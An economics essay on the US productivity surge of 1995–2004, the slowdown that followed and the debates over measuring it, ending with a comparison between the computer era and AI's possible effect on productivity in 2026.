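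In 1995–2000 IT capital grew 20.4 percent a year. The annual cost of using it fell 9.0 percent, while the cost of using intangible capital rose 1.2 percent, a gap of 10.2 points. Intangible capital therefore grew about 7.7 percent a year (20.4 − 1.25 × 10.2). By the same calculation, it shrank 0.7 percent a year in 2000–06. Investment in new intangible capital, which is not counted in output, went from growing 12.0 percent a year to falling 4.6 percent a year.

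Counting that intangible investment makes productivity growth faster in 1995–2000 than in 2000–06, instead of slower. The estimate for 1995–2000 rises from 2.51 to 2.95 percent a year, and the estimate for 2000–06 falls from 2.86 to 2.43 percent. In the late 1990s firms were producing more than the statistics recorded. Later they built less intangible capital and put more of their effort into output that the statistics include.

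The correction assumes that intangible investment follows IT investment closely. Martin Baily, who discussed the paper at Brookings, doubted that the method could replace direct observation and thought restructuring deserved more weight. An independent series, built from spending on research, training and similar items, also slowed sharply after 2000 but kept growing, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

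### The forecasts of 2007

By 2007 most forecasters expected fairly fast productivity growth to continue. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, projected about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence that growth would return to the low rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Other forecasts collected by Oliner and colleagues ranged from 2.0 percent (Gordon) to 2.6 percent (the president's Council of Economic Advisers).

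All of these forecasts were too high, though Gordon's came closest. Output per hour grew only a little over 1 percent a year in the 2010s, less than half the 1995–2004 rate. Oliner and colleagues had a central estimate of 2.25 percent and a range of roughly 1.5 to 3.1 percent. Actual growth fell below even the bottom of that range, for which they assumed that TFP growth outside IT production would fall back to its 1973–2000 average of about 0.2 percent a year.

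The slowdown had begun before these forecasts appeared. In the March 2007 data, productivity growth averaged 3.3 percent a year for 2000–04 but 2.8 percent for 2000–06, which implies only about 1.8 percent a year in 2005 and 2006. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and official productivity figures are often revised. Growth in 1996, for example, was first reported as 0.8 percent and later revised to 2.7 percent.

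Forecasters had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. Jorgenson and colleagues recount that the Congressional Budget Office projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year in January 1997, when the surge was already under way, and 2.7 percent in January 2001. Each time, the office expected the next ten years to look much like the recent past.

### Was the slowdown real?

Smartphones, free search engines and online maps spread just as measured productivity growth fell, so some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the gains. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it got worse after 2004.

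Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that correcting the prices of IT equipment made the slowdown slightly worse. Official indexes had missed quality improvements both before and after the slowdown began, but the correction added more to growth in the earlier period because the United States made more of its own computers and chips then. They accepted that people benefited greatly from free online services, but most of that benefit came in leisure time, which was never part of market output, and it was too small to make up for the shortfall.

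Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, estimated that the economy would have produced about $2.7 trillion more in 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, official statistics would have to have missed that much output. Most estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers were far lower. Productivity growth had also slowed in many other countries, and it had not slowed more in those where IT was more important.

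Syverson also considered whether firms were paying people to make products and then giving the products away, which would make total income exceed total spending. Income did exceed spending, but the gap opened before the slowdown and reflected high profits more than wages. Mismeasurement may still have grown somewhat, but these tests make it very unlikely that it explains most of the slowdown.

### The end of a one-time gain

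The slowdown began too early for the financial crisis of 2008 to have caused it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession*, dated it to the years before the recession began in December 2007. He also checked whether the housing and credit bubble had distorted the figures, and found no support for this in industry data or in comparisons between states. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it intensively, the same groups in which Stiroh had found the acceleration. Fernald concluded that growth had returned to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from IT.

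Growth accounting leads to a similar conclusion. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimated that making and using IT added about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1995–2004 and about 0.6 in 2004–12, slightly less than before 1995. That drop accounts for more than half of the slowdown, and much of the rest came from slower TFP growth outside IT production. Some of this slower TFP growth would be expected if the cost cutting of the early 2000s had ended, though growth accounting cannot show this directly.

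Gordon took the argument further in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). In 2000 he had doubted that computers were doing much for the industries that bought them. He now accepted that computers and the internet had revived productivity growth, but only for eight years, from 1996 to 2004. By comparison, electricity, the car, indoor plumbing and the other inventions of the late nineteenth century had supported fast growth for about eight decades. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he put TFP growth at 0.57 percent a year in 1970–94, 1.03 percent in 1994–2004 and 0.40 percent in 2004–14. He argued that growth slowed because offices and shops had replaced paper with computers, barcode scanners and electronic catalogs, and could make that change only once.

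This explanation fits the timing and the industry evidence well. Replacing a paper catalog raises the level of productivity, but growth falls back when the job is finished, even if the firm keeps the whole gain. The explanation is weaker as a forecast, because the end of one set of improvements does not rule out others. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel thought the IT revolution was not over. They argued that chips were still improving quickly and that the official price index for microprocessors had probably missed much of the improvement.

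## How long the payoff took, and the comparison with AI

Computers took 44 years to speed up American productivity growth, counting from the first commercial machines, or 14 years counting from the IBM PC. The end date is also debatable, because growth in output per hour sped up in 1995, but total factor productivity outside IT production, where Paul David had expected the delayed gains, rose most after 2000.

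| Starting point | Years to 1995 | Years to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial computers, 1951 | 44 | 49 |
| Microprocessor, about 1971 | 24 | 29 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | 19 |

Counting from 1951 suits the claim that computers repeated the history of electricity, because it starts both technologies at their commercial launch. Edison's first power stations opened about forty years before the productivity surge of the 1920s. The 1951 date also suited Gordon's argument that by 2000 computers had already had plenty of time to raise productivity. David counted from the microprocessor, which made small, cheap computers possible. By that count, the 1995 surge came about 16 years sooner than the one from electricity had. The IBM PC is a reasonable starting point for claims about office work, because few office workers had their own computer before it.

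The length of electricity's delay depends just as much on the starting date. In *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's and Joseph Henry's work on electric current in the 1830s.

All these counts measure how long productivity growth took to speed up. Computers were contributing to that growth long before then, with IT supplying nearly a third of the growth in output per hour in 1974–90.

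### Whether a second surge was due

Electrification raised productivity growth in more than one wave. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, compared labor productivity in the electrification and computer eras. He found that growth had also slowed during electrification, at roughly the same stage as in 2004–12, and then sped up again. If computers followed the same course, the slowdown after 2004 was a pause, and Gordon was wrong to treat the surge as a one-time gain.

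In a 2018 talk, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson lined up the years 1890–1940 with 1970–2020. On that timeline, a second acceleration should have begun in the 2010s, but it did not begin then. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, Syverson estimated that output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in that decade. Other estimates are nearer 1 percent. Growth picked up only in 2022, about ten years later than the comparison with electrification implied.

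Gordon noted in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* that TFP growth since 1970 had averaged only about a third of its 1920–70 rate. The internal combustion engine spread in the same years as the electric motor, so electricity alone does not explain the second acceleration.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. David had pointed out that the national accounts leave out most of the intangible capital that firms build when they reorganize. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how the resulting error changes over time.

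Suppose a firm uses $100 million of labor and ordinary capital a year to make $100 million of goods. In the second year it uses a tenth of those resources to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. In the third year everyone returns to making goods, and the new procedures add $2 million of output, just enough to repay their cost over time.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
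| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| New procedures built (not counted) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Labor and ordinary capital | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the new procedures (not counted) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured TFP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| True TFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP falls by 10 percent and then rises by 13 percent, though true TFP never changes. In the second year, the statistics omit $10 million of output because they do not count new procedures as a product. In the third year, they omit an input, because the procedures now help to make the goods. The extra 2 percent of output per worker is real, but it is a return on an investment that appears in the statistics as a gain in efficiency.

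In an economy, some firms are building this capital while others are already using it. Measured TFP growth is too low while investment in the capital is rising quickly, and too high once that investment levels off and the stock is in use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure, once they count the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software. Software accounts for most of the difference. In an earlier calculation through 2016, they put the correction at 12.4 percent for software and 3.7 percent for hardware. By then, hardware had reached the later part of the curve, where official figures overstate growth.

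The error built up over almost fifty years, so it averages about 0.3 of a percentage point a year. An error of that size matters, but it is far too small to explain the slowdown that began in the 1970s, which David put at more than two percentage points a year.

### The same computers under different managers

European firms could buy the same computers as American ones, yet Europe's productivity growth did not speed up after 1995. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, studied multinationals operating in Europe to see whether the difference lay in the place or in the firms. They found that the American-owned multinationals also had a productivity surge and got more output from their IT than the others did, particularly in the industries behind the US acceleration.

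Since both groups operated in Europe, European laws and markets are an unlikely explanation. Takeovers provide a better test. The productivity of a European establishment's IT rose after an American multinational bought it, but not after a multinational from another country did. American buyers may have been better at picking establishments that were about to improve, but other multinationals also had reason to look for them.

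Bloom and colleagues also surveyed management practices and attribute most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", which covers how a firm hires, promotes, rewards and dismisses staff. This supports David's view that the gains depend on changing the work around the machine. It also means that two firms with the same equipment can wait very different lengths of time for the gains, and a badly managed one may never see much benefit.

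### What would count against the delay account

A delay can explain away any disappointing result if no one says how long it should last. In the 2018 talk, Syverson listed three other reasons why growth might be slow while a technology looks impressive: the hopes are false, the statistics miss the gains, or a few firms capture the benefits while others waste resources fighting over them. Slow growth alone is not enough to tell any of these from a delay.

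More detailed evidence can help test whether the payoff from new technology depends on reorganization. If it does, firms that reorganize should gain more from the same equipment, as the American multinationals apparently did. The J-curve can explain weak measured productivity only if firms are spending heavily on training and redesign at the same time.

The industry evidence is mixed, since IT intensity predicted which industries sped up after 1995 but not after 2000. The delay account is weakest on timing. Forty years from the microprocessor is about 2011, and Syverson's comparison also pointed to the 2010s, but growth was slow in that decade. David had refused to treat the history of electricity as a forecast, and the slow growth of the 2010s supports his caution. The weaker claim that reorganization takes time and pays off unevenly still holds.

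### Recognizing the surge as it happened

Daly joined the San Francisco Fed in the mid-1990s and recalls that official data for 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in productivity. Later revisions showed that growth had begun to speed up before 1995. At the time, standard models implied that the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates to stop a tight labor market from pushing up inflation.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, distrusted the productivity figures because they did not fit the surge in IT investment. Executives were describing gains that the national totals did not show. Retailers and wholesalers were reducing their stocks with inventory systems, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to make fewer empty trips. The Fed stayed patient, and the boom continued. Greenspan was right, but this one case does not show that executives' reports are generally a better guide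 than official data, because firms also describe successes with technologies that never raise national productivity much.

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster tried to work out what a careful analyst could have known in the late 1990s. Their statistical model assumes the economy is in either a high-growth or a low-growth period, each of which tends to last for years, and estimates the probability of each from the data. With data through 2025, the model clearly places the late 1990s in a high-growth period. With data only through 1997, the probability of a high-growth period was rising, but such a period was still far from certain. An analyst at the time would have had a harder task, because the model used revised figures that nobody had in 1997.

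For the fourth quarter of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. Labor productivity also gave the stronger signal in the 1997 test. Heavy investment could explain the gap in both cases, since capital deepening raises output per hour but not TFP.

Abdelrahman and Foerster call this a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a weak one because the model's estimates, which were uncertain at the start of a real surge, would also be uncertain during a temporary uptick. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the model's probability has risen this far and then fallen back.

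### The comparison with AI in 2026

Syverson estimates that output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If growth stayed at that rate for a decade instead of returning to 1.5 percent, output per person would be about 7 percent higher. But the increase of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth is smaller than the increases of 1 to 1.5 points that, by Syverson's estimate, followed earlier general-purpose technologies and lasted a decade or two.

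The latest official data continue this trend but do not strengthen it. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and by 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

The yearly figure is the better guide, because quarterly growth is erratic and the first estimates often change. The bureau first estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*), then revised it to 1.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*).

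Most of the pickup probably began without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that its causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code and images. Syverson similarly points out in the Economic Innovation Group essay that growth sped up when AI investment was still small and workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at an unusual rate after the pandemic. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing by now even if it did not start the pickup.

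Economists have looked for AI's contribution to productivity by comparing industries, much as Stiroh did for computers. Syverson found that contributions to productivity growth rose somewhat more in sectors where more firms used AI in 2025, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation most, because its contribution rose a lot while it used little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but with so few sectors it is hard to justify dropping one because it doesn't fit.

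In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the national productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, but AI use explained little of the pickup. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) suggest watching whether productivity in the industries most exposed to AI pulls further ahead of the rest, which had not clearly happened by July 2026.

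AI could still have a large effect later. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting gains are likely as firms learn to use the technology. Syverson warns that, because of the J-curve, official figures could understate the gains from a new technology for well over a decade, so slow growth would not show that AI had failed. The warning about the data is fair, but it also makes an optimistic forecast very hard to refute.

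In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to fall short of even the brief productivity surge that computers produced. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and a spreadsheet that adds a column gets the sum right. Generative AI produces work that looks finished but may contain plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls the time spent checking a "verification tax".

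Two of the studies Frey cites found opposite effects of AI on productivity. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14 percent on average, and novices gained most. In the other, a trial, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower when working on their own projects.

The programming trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. Better systems should need less checking, particularly in programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors. Frey's argument is stronger for law and medicine, where mistakes are serious and harder to spot, and where someone has to take responsibility for the result.

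There are also reasons to expect AI to pay off faster than computers did. Manufacturers in 1900 had to wait for old factories to wear out, but a firm can start using AI without buying much equipment. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that most firms using AI rent intangible capital from AI suppliers.

Renting does not reorganize the work, however, and the same survey found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Daly gives the example of lenders that use AI to review loan documents but leave the rest of the process unchanged. She compares this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the factory floor as it was.

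Unlike the electric motor, AI can also speed up research. Carollo and colleagues point to the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and to the use of AI coding tools in developing AI itself. If faster research leads to better products and methods, TFP could rise sooner than it did with electricity. Firms would still have to put the new methods to use, which was the slow part in earlier cases.

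Daly suggests the remaining wait might also be short because AI dates from the 1940s and 1950s, so much of the delay may already be over. As with the computer, though, the estimate depends on which starting date is used. Forty years from AI's beginnings would have brought the payoff in the 1980s or 1990s, while forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would bring it in 2062.
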